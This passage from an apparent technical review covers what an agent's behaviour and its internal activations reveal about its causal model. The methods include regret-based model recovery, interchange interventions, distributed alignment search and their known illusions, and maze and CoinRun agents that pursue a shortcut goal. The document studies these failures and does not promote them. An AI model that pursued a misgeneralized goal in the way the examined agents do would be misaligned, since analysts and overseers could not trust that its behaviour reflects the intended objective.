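| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate reveals p fairly accurately if it maintains that rate on very long goals. Rare events are harder to measure. If p = 0.001, an agent with δ = 0.1 and 100 attempts could give an estimate of p that is off by 0.003, three times the probability itself. An analyst who cares about a rare accident could learn almost nothing about how likely the agent takes it to be. The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain information about the environment, but it doesn't show whether the agent uses an internal model to plan.

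### An experiment with agents that broke the assumptions

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of their procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents took between 500 and 10,000 random steps, built a model from what they saw and used it to plan. The procedure used only the agents' choices. The researchers trained ten agents for each amount of experience and measured the mean error in the recovered probabilities.

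| Random steps in training | Maximum depth 10 | Maximum depth 50 | Maximum depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

All of the agents failed completely on some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The procedure still worked, apparently because the agents did well on average.

Increasing the depth from 50 to 600 made little difference, which suggests that most of the remaining error came from the agents' limited experience. With 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each of the 100 state-action combinations about 100 times. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 trials typically gives an error of about 0.03, which is close to the lowest figure in the table, so the procedure seems to have recovered what the agents had learned, including their mistakes.

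The experiment favoured the method because the agents already had an explicit model to find and followed it consistently. The experiment didn't include a network trained directly to choose actions, which might give less consistent answers.

### Why immediate goals reveal so little

The method fails completely if an agent can pursue only goals that it must reach with its next action. Suppose an agent at a fork in a path goes left when its goal is to reach food on the next step. If the agent is perfect, left must be at least as likely as right to lead to food. But a perfect agent could go left whether both chances were 1% or both were 99%.

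Richens and colleagues prove this more generally, using an environment in which every action has the same effects. Any choice is then optimal for any immediate goal, whatever the probabilities are, so any set of optimal choices is compatible with any value from 0 to 1 for a given probability. The choices may show which action is better, but they put no limit on how likely either is to work.

Carrying an umbrella is also an immediate decision, but it revealed a probability of 0.8 because the analyst compared the unknown chance of rain with a known α and a known payoff for carrying the umbrella. In the longer goals, the number of successes provides the scale for comparison.

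### What new goals leave untested

Changing the goal measures what an agent's own actions lead to, so it suits the study of levers, but it doesn't reveal everything that changing the environment does. Richens and colleagues consider an environment whose state is two variables, X and Y, that change at the same time. An agent can plan for any goal there if it knows how likely each combination of X and Y is after each action, even if it doesn't know whether X causes Y or Y causes X. They conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals.

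X could be the reading on a barometer and Y the weather. If none of the agent's actions moves the needle independently of the weather, the agent can achieve every goal as well as possible and still be wrong about whether the needle causes rain. An analyst could test it on thousands of goals in the ordinary environment without finding the mistake, because someone would have to move the needle to expose it.

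## What can behaviour not settle about an agent's causal model?

A policy that relies on a shortcut violates the low-regret assumption behind Richens and Everitt's theorem, so nothing guarantees that the recovered causal model is accurate. The analyst can still run the recovery procedure, but the result depends on how the policy goes wrong.

Some agents act consistently on a false belief. For the agent that treats a barometer needle as a cause of rain, the procedure returns a graph with an arrow from the needle to the rain. An analyst with a simulator can then lower the needle, count the rainy days and see that the agent assumes an effect that doesn't exist.

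Other policies don't act on any fixed probability. The umbrella carrier that switched when the chance of forced clouds was 50% behaved as if clouds bring rain with probability 0.8. If the analyst raises the umbrella's worth from 0.6 to 0.7, an agent acting on that probability should switch at 0.375, because 1 − 0.375 × 0.8 = 0.7. If the agent still switches at 0.5, the implied probability is 0.6. Perhaps it just carries the umbrella whenever clouds are more likely than not. That rule works perfectly while the umbrella is worth 0.6, so training at that value would never expose it, but the conflict between the two estimates does.

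If a policy never switches in the barometer test, the analyst needs a control, such as forcing rain with probability α and dry weather otherwise. With the umbrella worth 0.6, an agent that understands α should switch at α = 0.4. If it doesn't, it is probably ignoring α, and its failure to switch in the barometer test is no evidence about how it models the needle.

Poor results under an intervention don't prove that an agent has a false model, because an agent with an accurate model can still plan badly. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) separates these two causes by comparing the original agent, the same agent with the true model swapped in, and a near-optimal reference policy. The gain from the swap measures the return lost to the false model, and the remaining gap to the reference measures the return lost to the agent's other errors. Running more episodes of the original agent can't replace the swap.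 If returns lie between 0 and 1, the paper's formula estimates the loss from the false model to within about 0.1, with 95% confidence, after 1,000 episodes of each policy. The method works only for agents whose world model an analyst can replace.

### The agent's model and the true one

Richens and colleagues aim to recover the true environment from an agent's choices between goals. They note that the same algorithm recovers the agent's own model if their assumptions are changed slightly. The original assumption compares the agent's success rate with the best possible rate in the real environment, while the modified one measures both rates in the agent's model.

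A robot might act as if it can pick up a cup 90% of the time when the true figure is 50%. The analyst lets it choose between a goal that requires more than k successes in 100 attempts and one that requires at most k. The robot chooses the first goal until k reaches 90. At k = 80, it therefore aims for more than 80 successes, which is almost impossible, when it would almost certainly achieve the other goal. It fails the original condition badly, but its choice is the best one according to its own model, so it meets the modified condition and the algorithm returns an estimate of about 0.9.

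To find a shortcut, an analyst should recover the agent's own model and compare it with the simulator. But measuring how often the agent succeeds no longer verifies the condition, because the condition concerns success in the agent's own model, which the analyst can't see. The analyst can only check whether the recovered model also predicts the agent's choices on new goals. Richens and colleagues add that their procedure can understate what an agent knows if the agent plans badly.

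In *Subjective Causality*, Halpern and Piermont (2024) derive an agent's causal model from its preferences over interventions. The agent ranks actions such as "push the needle low", including conditional ones such as "if it is cloudy, push the needle low". Suppose the day is dry and a condition fixes every other detail of the situation. If the agent is indifferent between pushing the needle low and doing so while making it rain, the push already causes rain in its model. If it is indifferent between pushing the needle low and doing so while keeping the day dry, the push does not change the weather in its model.

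They prove that a causal model, a set of probabilities and a utility function can reproduce the agent's preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

- **Cancellation:** the agent's ranking depends only on what each action does in each situation, and these comparisons add up consistently.
- **Model uniqueness:** the agent is unsure only about outside circumstances, and not about the causal equations.
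- **Definiteness:** every intervention leads to some value of every other variable.
- **Centeredness:** setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing.
- **Recursivity:** there are no causal loops.

An agent that violates any of these axioms has no model of this kind to recover. For an agent that satisfies them, the model is unique only if exactly one value of each variable passes the indifference test. An agent that stays indoors may not care whether it rains, so it would be indifferent in both barometer comparisons, and we couldn't tell from its preferences what it thinks the needle does. In *Causality*, Schenone (2018) uses different axioms to derive a unique causal graph from preferences.

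Both approaches would be hard to apply to a trained network. Even without conditional actions, ten yes-or-no variables allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 interventions, since the analyst can leave each variable alone or set it to either value. The analyst also sees only the action a policy selects, not a full ranking of the actions. Richens and colleagues argue that most current systems don't satisfy the strong rationality assumptions of such theorems.

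### Two models that fit the same behaviour

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines what an analyst can predict about an agent in a new environment after observing the results of all its possible decisions in the old one. The analysis assumes that the agent maximises its expected payoff according to its own model, and that the agent is *grounded*, which means its model gives the right probabilities for the results of every decision in the old environment.

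Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Patients come in five equally common types, which nobody can tell apart directly. A patient's blood pressure, Z, is either 0 or 1. The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that fixes Z at 1. The table gives two models the AI might have. Each pair of entries shows whether the patient recovers on treatment 0 and on treatment 1.

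| Patient type | Usual Z | Without second drug, both models | Z fixed at 1, first model | Z fixed at 1, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | 0 | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | 0 | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | 1 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | 0 | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| Recovery rate | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

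Without the second drug, the two models agree about every patient, and the AI prescribes treatment 1 whichever model it has, so no amount of data from these patients could show which one it has. With the second drug, an AI with the first model still prescribes treatment 1, but an AI with the second model prescribes treatment 0.

The data do set some limits. The second drug changes nothing for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure is already 1. Treatment 1 cures both types, which make up 40% of patients, while treatment 0 cures only type 4, or 20%. Nobody has seen the other 60% of patients when Z is 1, so the AI could believe anything about them. In the worst case for treatment 1, the AI believes that all of them would recover on treatment 0 and none on treatment 1. Treatment 1's advantage is then 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4. In the worst case for treatment 0, those beliefs are reversed, and treatment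 0's advantage is 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8.

Bellot and colleagues report these bounds. The second model in the table reaches −0.4. The first gives treatment 0 a disadvantage of only 0.6, but would reach −0.8 if treatment 1 also cured type 2.

### When an analyst can rule out a decision

The same worst-case reasoning gives a general test. Suppose the outcome Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the agent has no other information about the case, and an intervention sets Z to z. The analyst can be certain that the agent won't choose decision d* if and only if some other decision d satisfies

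P_d(Z = z, Y = 1) + P_d*(Z = z, Y = 0) > 1,

where the subscript shows which decision the agent took when the data came in. In words, d must beat d* even if every case in which Z was not already z would fail under d and succeed under d*. In the medical example, the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 for ruling out treatment 0 and 0.2 + 0 = 0.2 for ruling out treatment 1, so the analyst can't rule out either.

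Neither term can exceed the share of cases in which Z was already z under that decision. If that share is half or less for every decision, the test can't succeed, whatever the outcomes were. The share is 40% in the medical example, so no recovery rates could have made the AI's choice predictable. In CoinRun's original training levels, the coin was always at the end, so the share of cases with it elsewhere was zero. The interventions that expose a shortcut tend to create situations that are rare or absent in training, and behaviour in training is least informative about those situations.

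Data from other experiments on the same variables can tighten the bounds if the agent's model is also accurate there. Weaker assumptions loosen them. If the medical AI's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 in total, the bounds of −0.4 and −0.8 become −0.55 and −0.88. If the AI pursues its own notion of health, which agrees with the measured one in at least 90% of cases where the patient recovers, the bounds become −0.64 and −0.82. If the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what, its past behaviour doesn't constrain its choice at all.

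### Whether the agent thinks a decision is harmful or unfair

Some questions about an agent's model concern what would have happened to the same person under a different decision. Bellot and colleagues define the harm of treatment 1, compared with treatment 0, as the share of patients who would recover on treatment 0 but not on treatment 1. Without the second drug, treatment 0 cures 40% of patients and treatment 1 cures 60%. These rates are compatible with any harm from zero, if everyone cured by treatment 0 would also be cured by treatment 1, to 40%, if no patient would be cured by both.

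In general, if the recovery rates are r₀ and r₁, the harm lies between max(0, r₀ − r₁) and min(r₀, 1 − r₁). The paper's formula gives the same range for this example but doesn't fit the paper's definition of harm. If both treatments always worked, nobody would be harmed, yet the formula's lower bound would be 1.

Behaviour reveals even less about perceived fairness. Bellot and colleagues ask how the agent thinks the expected outcome for people in one group would change if they belonged to another. If 70% of the first group do well, the answer could be anything from a fall of 70 percentage points to a rise of 30. The range is always 100 points wide and always includes zero, so an analyst can never conclude from behaviour alone that the agent regards its decision as unfair, or as nearly fair, by this definition.

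*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) shows that recovering the probability of every result of every action generally isn't enough to determine counterfactuals, because these probabilities leave open how chance factors link the results of different actions in the same case. The exception is an environment in which each action has only one possible result.

### Why goals and beliefs can trade places

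Behaviour alone also can't determine an agent's goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat a policy as the output of a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward into actions and may be irrational. They show that any reward is compatible with any policy, because the planner might ignore the reward and produce that policy anyway. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't remove this ambiguity.

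Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either. One very simple explanation is that the agent has no preferences and just follows its policy. Another is that it gets a reward for each action the policy prescribes. A short program can build either explanation from the policy, so both are about as simple as an explanation can be. For every sensible explanation, there is also one of similar complexity in which the agent has the opposite goal and pursues it as badly as possible.

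Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the environment is known, but false beliefs create the same ambiguity. Someone who carries an umbrella on rainy days may want to stay dry and believe that umbrellas keep the rain off, or want to get wet and believe that umbrellas attract it. Levine cites their result in concluding that behaviour alone can't reveal both an agent's goal and its causal model.

When an agent relies on a shortcut, its behaviour may not show whether it has the wrong goal or a false causal assumption. The CoinRun agent that runs past the coin may have the goal of reaching the end of the level, or it may have the goal of getting the reward and wrongly assume that reaching the end will bring it. Langosco and colleagues describe the failure as a wrong goal, but the same episodes fit either explanation.

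To choose between explanations that fit the behaviour equally well, an analyst has to make an assumption that doesn't come from the behaviour. If we assume, for example, that the umbrella carrier maximises its expected payoff, believes the stated probabilities, and values a dry day without an umbrella at 1 and a wet one at 0, then the forced-rain control measures how much it values carrying the umbrella. If it switches at α = 0.4, that value is 0.6, and the cloud test can then measure the agent's belief about clouds.

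### How many observations are enough

Even when the goal is known and the agent is competent, Richens and Everitt's theorem assumes that the analyst knows the policy's exact action probabilities. In practice, each trial usually shows only one action. Levine lists as an open problem how many trials it would take to determine the causal graph and its probabilities to a given accuracy, and how that number depends on the agent's regret. The suggested starting point is an environment with only two variables, where researchers can calculate exactly which models fit the observed behaviour. No solution appears to have been published between September and early December 2026.

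Precisely locating the point where a policy switches from one option to another could take many trials, because the analyst has to test close to that point, where many policies choose almost at random. By a rough calculation, about 65 trials are enough to identify an agent's preferred option with 95% confidence if the agent chooses it 60% of the time, but the analyst needs nearly 7,000 if the agent chooses it only 51% of the time.

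## How are causal hypotheses tested inside the network?

The medical AI in Bellot and colleagues' example would have made the same ordinary prescriptions under either of two causal models. An analyst who has a copy of a network can also examine how it arrives at its action. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that networks are in one way easier to study than brains or economies, because a researcher can measure and set every activation exactly. But a large network has many unlabeled activations, so the analyst needs a way to connect them to variables such as which side of a maze holds a reward pill.

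### What a probe shows

The simplest tool is a *linear probe*, a classifier that predicts a variable from a weighted sum of activations. The analyst runs the policy in many mazes, records the activations in one layer, and fits the weights so that the sum predicts whether the pill is on the left or right. If the probe is also accurate in new mazes, the layer contains information about the pill's position.

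A probe can find information that the policy doesn't use. The agent that followed the floor in the grass-and-sand maze still received the pill as part of its input, so a probe might well find the pill's position in an early layer, even though the agent ignored it. A probe tests only the first of the three conditions that *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) lists for saying that an internal state represents a property: the state carries information about the property, the system uses that information to do the task, and the state can be wrong.

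A failed linear probe is only weak evidence that the information is absent, because the network may store it in a form that no weighted sum of activations can recover.

### Swapping activations between two inputs

To find out whether the network uses some activations, the analyst has to change them. An *interchange intervention* replaces some of the activations in one run with those that the network produces on another input. Geiger and colleagues build a general theory around this operation. They ask whether a small causal model is a *causal abstraction* of the network, which means that interventions on the model and the corresponding interventions on the network have corresponding effects. In practice, the test works like this:

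1. Write the hypothesis as a small causal model with inputs, an output and one or more variables in between.
2. Choose which activations are supposed to carry each of the variables in between.
3. Run the network on a *base* input, but replace the chosen activations with those from a *source* input, and let the network finish.
4. Give the same variable in the causal model its value from the source, and work out the model's output.
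5. Repeat this for many pairs of inputs and count how often the two outputs agree.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task whose input is four shapes. The right answer is "true" if the first two shapes match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. An obvious hypothesis is that the network works out whether each pair matches and then compares the two results.

If the base is triangle, triangle, triangle, square, only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false". If the source is square, triangle, triangle, triangle, only the last pair matches, so the answer is also "false". Replacing the base's value for "the first pair matches" with the source's value means neither pair matches, so the causal model's answer becomes "true". If the network also switches to "true", it can't have copied the source's answer, since neither input produces "true" without the swap. Something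 in the swapped activations must act as a record of whether the first pair matches.

The proportion of swaps that agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA. For n pairs of a base b and a source s,

IIA = (1/n) × Σ 1[ N(b, h ← h(s)) = C(b, V ← V(s)) ].

Here N is the network's output when the activations h take their values from the source, C is the causal model's output when the variable V takes its value from the source, and 1[…] is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. If the base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so the formula measures how often the network and the causal model agree without intervention.

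### A wrong hypothesis with a perfect score

High agreement can mislead in the same way as a good training score. Suppose a maze policy actually follows the floor, turning left on grass and right on sand, but the analyst hypothesizes that it follows the pill. The analyst's causal model therefore has one intermediate variable, the pill's side, and its output is a turn towards that side. The analyst unknowingly picks the activations that carry the floor type to represent the pill's side.

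In the training mazes, the floor always indicates the pill's side. Replacing the agent's floor activations with those from a source maze makes it turn the way the source's floor indicates. This is always the direction of the source's pill, as the hypothesis predicts, so the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%.

All four combinations of floor and pill give 16 pairs of base and source. The agent still turns the way the source's floor indicates, but in half of the sources the pill is on the other side. The network matches the hypothesis in 8 of the 16 pairs, or 50%.

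The policy may also have activations that encode the pill's side without affecting the turn. The table compares the two sets of activations, assuming that each set encodes its variable perfectly and that all combinations are equally common.

| | Floor activations | Pill activations |
|---|---|---|
| Probe predicts pill side, training mazes | 100% | 100% |
| Probe predicts pill side, all four combinations | 50% | 100% |
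| IIA for "follows the pill", training mazes | 100% | 50% |
| IIA for "follows the pill", all four combinations | 50% | 50% |
| IIA for "follows the floor", all four combinations | 100% | 50% |

An analyst who used only training mazes would get perfect probe accuracy and perfect IIA on the floor activations, and would wrongly conclude that the policy follows the pill. As in a behavioural test, the inputs have to break the correlation.

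The analyst needs sources in which the floor and the pill disagree. If the sources are all training mazes, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is still 100% even when the bases include all four combinations of floor and pill, because the source alone determines both the agent's turn and the prediction.

An IIA of 50% is also easy to misread, because with only two possible turns, swapping activations unrelated to the decision gives 50% as well. Separating the results by source helps distinguish irrelevant activations from mislabeled ones. For the floor activations, agreement is 100% when the source's floor and pill match and 0% when they don't. This is strong evidence that these activations affect the decision and that the analyst has mislabeled them.

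### Learning which directions to swap

So far, each variable has had its own activations, but trained networks usually spread a variable over many activations that also carry other variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a tiny example. A network has two inputs, p and q, and should output "true" only if both are 1. It has two internal activations:

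- h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q
- h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The output is "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. Suppose the analyst guesses that h₁ carries p. The base has p = 0 and q = 1, and the source has p = 1 and q = 1. If the guess is right, replacing the base's h₁ with the source's should change the output to "true". But the swap gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output stays "false".

The guess about p was nearly right. The network does keep p and q separate, but each as a combination of both activations. p equals 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂, and q equals 0.94h₂ − 0.34h₁. Using these combinations as coordinates amounts to rotating the pair of activations by 20 degrees. If the analyst rotates the pair, swaps the coordinate for p and rotates back, h₁ + h₂ becomes 1.88 and the output is "true", as predicted.

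*Distributed alignment search*, the method that the paper introduces, finds such a rotation automatically. The analyst chooses a layer and the number of directions to swap. If P is the operation that keeps only the part of a list of activations lying along those directions, a swap produces

h_new = h_base + P(h_source − h_base).

The search begins with arbitrary directions. After each swap, it compares the network's output with the causal model's and adjusts the directions slightly to bring the two outputs closer. The network's weights stay fixed.

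Geiger and colleagues trained a small network on the matching-pairs task and tested three causal models. All three solve the task perfectly, so no behavioural test could have distinguished them.

| Causal model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works out whether each pair matches | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| Works out only whether the first pair matches, then answers | 90% | 56% | 50% |
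| Stores the first object, then answers | 52% | 53% | 51% |

These results are for a layer of 16 activations with 8 directions per variable. A search limited to swapping whole groups of neurons never got above 60% for the model that checks both pairs. The figures are the best of three runs on the pairs used to train the search, which could inflate them, but a later study found the same pattern on new pairs.

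Even with 100% agreement, a layer may store only the inputs from which the hypothesized variable is computed. In another experiment, the language model BERT decided whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". A search found directions that matched the variable "the first word implies the second" with an IIA of 100%. But a further search split these directions into two parts, one for the identity of each word, with 98% agreement. The layer stored the two words, and the network must have related them afterwards. An analyst who stopped after the first search might have expected the network to have learned implication in general, when it may have learned only particular pairs of words. In the matching-pairs network, the same kind of split failed (about 51%), so that network had discarded the objects and kept only whether they matched.

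### Whether any hypothesis can be made to fit

A rotation is a simple way to re-express activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the search may use any reversible function, however complicated, then any causal model that solves the task is a perfect abstraction of any network that solves it, under a few conditions. Each layer must preserve all the information about the input and be able to produce every possible output. The network must also be big enough to fit the causal model's variables, and the possible inputs must be countable, as pieces of text are.

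Roughly, a complicated enough function can determine which input produced each set of activations and arrange the coordinates so that every swap produces activations that happen to give the desired output. The function is then performing the computation that the analyst wanted to attribute to the network.

Their experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. One task used prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". With a flexible function, the search reached 100% IIA on language models with random weights. On the matching-pairs task, untrained networks reached over 80%. Flexible functions also removed the differences between layers, with nearly perfect scores in all three, so they don't help find where a network computes something. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal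 Meaning?* (2026) makes the related theoretical point that exact agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where the network represents each variable. To show that, the analyst has to assign each variable a separate block of activations.

The theorem doesn't apply when the search is limited to rotations, and in the experiments the scores from rotations followed the language model's ability more closely as it trained. But rotations still sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, and Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't justify the restriction on principle. Researchers had a similar unresolved argument about probes, because a powerful enough probe can memorise an answer instead of decoding it from the activations.

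*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts the theorem but argues that the approach still has value. Even a contrived match gives an analyst control over the network, at least in principle. But a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with inputs that weren't used in the search, and a contrived match doesn't. Sutter and colleagues' results support this, since their flexible function had low IIA on sentences with new names. The reply also cites experiments in which variables found with rotations helped predict how language models handled unfamiliar versions of a task, such as a price comparison in a different currency.

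This criterion helps guard against circular reasoning. The search adjusts its directions until the network matches the hypothesis, and the analyst then offers the match as evidence for the hypothesis. An analyst could make a similar mistake with Richens and Everitt's theorem about the causal models of competent agents. According to the same reply, such theorems do not limit how complicated the mapping between the causal model and the agent's internal states may be. An analyst who takes the theorem as a reason to look for the model, and searches with a very flexible function, might find the model whether or not the network uses anything like it.

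Two easy controls would expose much of this problem. The first is to run the same search on a copy of the network with random weights. The second is to check whether the hypothesis predicts what the network does without any swaps. In mazes where the floor and the pill indicate different ends, the policy that follows the floor goes to the wrong end, whichever coordinates are used for the swaps. If a hypothesis has a high IIA but fails to predict ordinary behaviour, the high score probably comes from the search.

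### Swaps that open an unused pathway

Rotations can also give misleading results. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that swapping the activation along a single direction can change the output as predicted even if the network never uses that direction in ordinary operation.

Suppose the maze policy has two activations, x and y. Activation x is 1 when the pill is on the left and −1 when it is on the right, but no later layer uses it. Activation y is 0 in every maze, but if it were 1, later layers would turn the agent left regardless of the floor, and if it were −1, they would turn it right. Swapping either activation alone between two mazes has no effect on the agent, in the case of x because no later layer uses it, and in the case of y because it is 0 in both mazes.

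A researcher can also swap activations along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The source has its pill on the left, so its activations are (1, 0), and the base has its pill on the right, at (−1, 0). Their positions along v differ by √2, so the swap adds √2 × v = (1, 1) to the base and produces (0, 1). The agent turns left, as it would if it followed the pill. However, the information about the pill came from x and the effect on the turn came from y, and the two are unrelated in ordinary mazes. A search that scores directions only by agreement will therefore score the diagonal highly.

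In this example, using all four combinations of floor and pill helps less than before. When the base and source have their pills on different sides, the swap always produces the predicted turn. When the pills are on the same side, the swap changes nothing and the agent follows the base's floor, which matches the prediction half the time. The IIA is therefore 75%, compared with 50% for the floor activations, although the policy ignores the pill in both cases. An analyst who tested only pairs with pills on different sides would get 100%. Here, too, the analyst can detect the mistake by checking how the policy behaves without the swap.

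Makelov and colleagues found this in a real language model, using the sentences about who gave what to whom. Their search found a direction that seemed to carry the position of a name, in a layer that earlier work had found contributed almost nothing to the task. Such misleading directions are especially likely in layers whose output passes through a matrix that maps many directions to zero, since those directions can carry information that never reaches the rest of the network. An analyst can remove the part of the direction that the matrix maps to zero and repeat the swap. In the maze example, removing x leaves only y, and the swap no longer has an effect.

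They also found a direction that did carry the name's position, in the running total that successive layers read from and add to, and they confirmed its role with further experiments. They conclude that swaps can still be useful, but that a successful swap needs supporting evidence.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their searches. Part of this disagreement is about what to call the effect. Makelov and colleagues also mention another description, in which a layer contains two directions that both carry the variable and normally cancel out, so that swapping one of them upsets the balance. Under either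 description, the swap shows what the network could do with the information, but an analyst looking for shortcuts wants to know what the network does with it in an ordinary maze.

### Activations that no input produces

The point (0, 1) in the maze example never occurs unless someone intervenes. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is a general problem. Suppose a network's natural activations for some class of inputs fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is 1.41 from the centre. The researchers tested three popular kinds of intervention, including a version of distributed alignment search, and all of them produced activations measurably different from natural ones.

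Intervening on a network's activations can produce values that natural inputs don't. This is often harmless because later layers ignore the difference, but it can also activate parts of the network that are normally inactive. In a small network that researchers built by hand, adding the average difference between two classes changed the decision as intended, but for one input it did so only through a unit that no natural input activated. An extended version of the network gave the intended answer in one context and an unrelated third answer in another. Finding all such cases would require testing every context, which the researchers concede is infeasible.

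One proposed remedy adds a penalty to the search for directions. For each swap, it averages the activations of natural inputs that already have the values the swap is supposed to produce, then penalises the swapped activations for being far from that average. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the swapped activations closer to natural ones without lowering the IIA. In an artificial task with ten classes, a search using only this penalty reduced the measured difference from 0.032 to 0.007, and the directions it found worked better on classes that the search hadn't used.

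Grant and colleagues say that smaller differences reduce the risk of activating hidden pathways but don't eliminate it, and they have no general way to tell harmful differences from harmless ones. The remedy also needs natural examples of each combination. If the causal model includes both the floor and the pill, the training mazes contain nothing to compare with a swap that is supposed to produce grass with a pill on the right, so the analyst would first have to build such mazes in a simulator.

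### Finding a carrier without an answer key

Distributed alignment search requires an expected output for every swap, which the analyst's causal model supplies. This is awkward when the policy may rely on a shortcut, because the analyst usually knows how the task should be done but not how the policy does it. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) takes the expected outputs from the network itself.

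The analyst provides only a list of possible answers and a rule for what a swap should do. In one task, a multiple-choice question asks for the colour of coconuts and labels its four options X, C, P and A. The variable is the position of the correct option. The list is the four labels in order, and the rule is that the base should take on the source's position. If this question is the base, and the network picks its second option but the source's fourth, the swap should change the answer from C to A. The method measures how the network divides its probability among the source's four options, then searches for directions that make the network divide it the same way among the base's options when swapped. It pairs questions at random and doesn't require the correct answers.

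On a standard set of tests, the method did about as well as distributed alignment search when both had the same data and training time. With Llama 3.1 8B, its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for the position of the correct option, averaged over layers, was 80%, compared with 77% for distributed alignment search and 33% for random directions. The method did worse on a task about the attributes of entities, where the network's probabilities were spread more thinly over the possible answers.

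The most relevant result for finding shortcuts comes from school science questions, about 80% of which the model Gemma 2 2B answered correctly. Muratore and Mathis examined 111 swaps in which the model had answered the source question wrongly. Directions trained on the model's own answers transferred the wrong answer to the base question in 85.9% of these swaps, compared with 72.1% for directions trained on the correct answers. The correct answers describe the task, so they are a poorer guide than the model's own answers to what the network computes when it makes a mistake.

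A method like this could find the activations in the maze policy that carry the choice between left and right, even if the analyst had no hypothesis about the floor or the pill. To learn what those activations respond to, the analyst would still have to vary the floor and the pill separately and see which one changes them. The search might also find only activations close to the output that represent the chosen action, which is the same whatever led to it.

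Muratore and Mathis also trained a controller that sets the variable directly, without a source input. It produced the requested answer 94.8% of the time on the multiple-choice task, but only 63.7% on an addition task where guessing would give 50%. They warn that other directions may pass the same test equally well, and that a swap can work through an unrelated pathway.

The directions that carry a variable for some inputs may matter less for others. When Muratore and Mathis relabelled the options with digits in the source question only, swapping the same directions still moved the model's answer to the base question to the source's position in at least 92% of cases. When the base question had the digits, the answer followed the source less than half the time, although the model answered 95% of such questions correctly without a swap. The model must have taken the position at least partly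 from somewhere else on those questions.

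## What have internal tests found in trained agents?

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of one of the mouse networks from Langosco and colleagues' maze experiment. During training, the cheese was always in the top right 5 × 5 squares, and the paper investigates what the network pursues when the cheese is elsewhere.

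### A mouse drawn to both the cheese and the corner

The mouse's behaviour already showed that it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Mini and colleagues first measured this in about 5,000 mazes where the two routes separate at some square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A statistical model that used three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the corner, predicted the outcome 82.4% of the time, so the choice depends partly on the maze. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after allowing for the number of steps.

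About halfway through, the network has 128 *channels*, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze. The researchers inspected these by eye and found 11 with high activations where the cheese is. To check whether the network uses these 11, they replaced the activations in those channels with those from another maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

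The 40% figure probably understates the channels' influence, because the new cheese position often requires the same move. The 11% figure suggests that the channels also carry some information about other features of the maze.

A cruder edit, setting one activation out of 32,768 to a high value, also often sent the mouse to the matching part of the maze, as if the cheese were there. Mini and colleagues scored such edits by the typical probability of each move along the direct path to the target. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track its location.

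The corner still attracted the mouse, and edits were less effective when the target was far from the route to the corner. Mini and colleagues also computed the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this difference made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the corner made the mouse more drawn to the corner, but subtracting it had no effect. They could weaken one goal and strengthen the other at the same time, which suggests the two have at least partly separate mechanisms.

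These edits don't show whether the 11 channels represent a goal or just record where the cheese is. A mouse that wanted the cheese but was wrong about where the cheese was would behave the same way.

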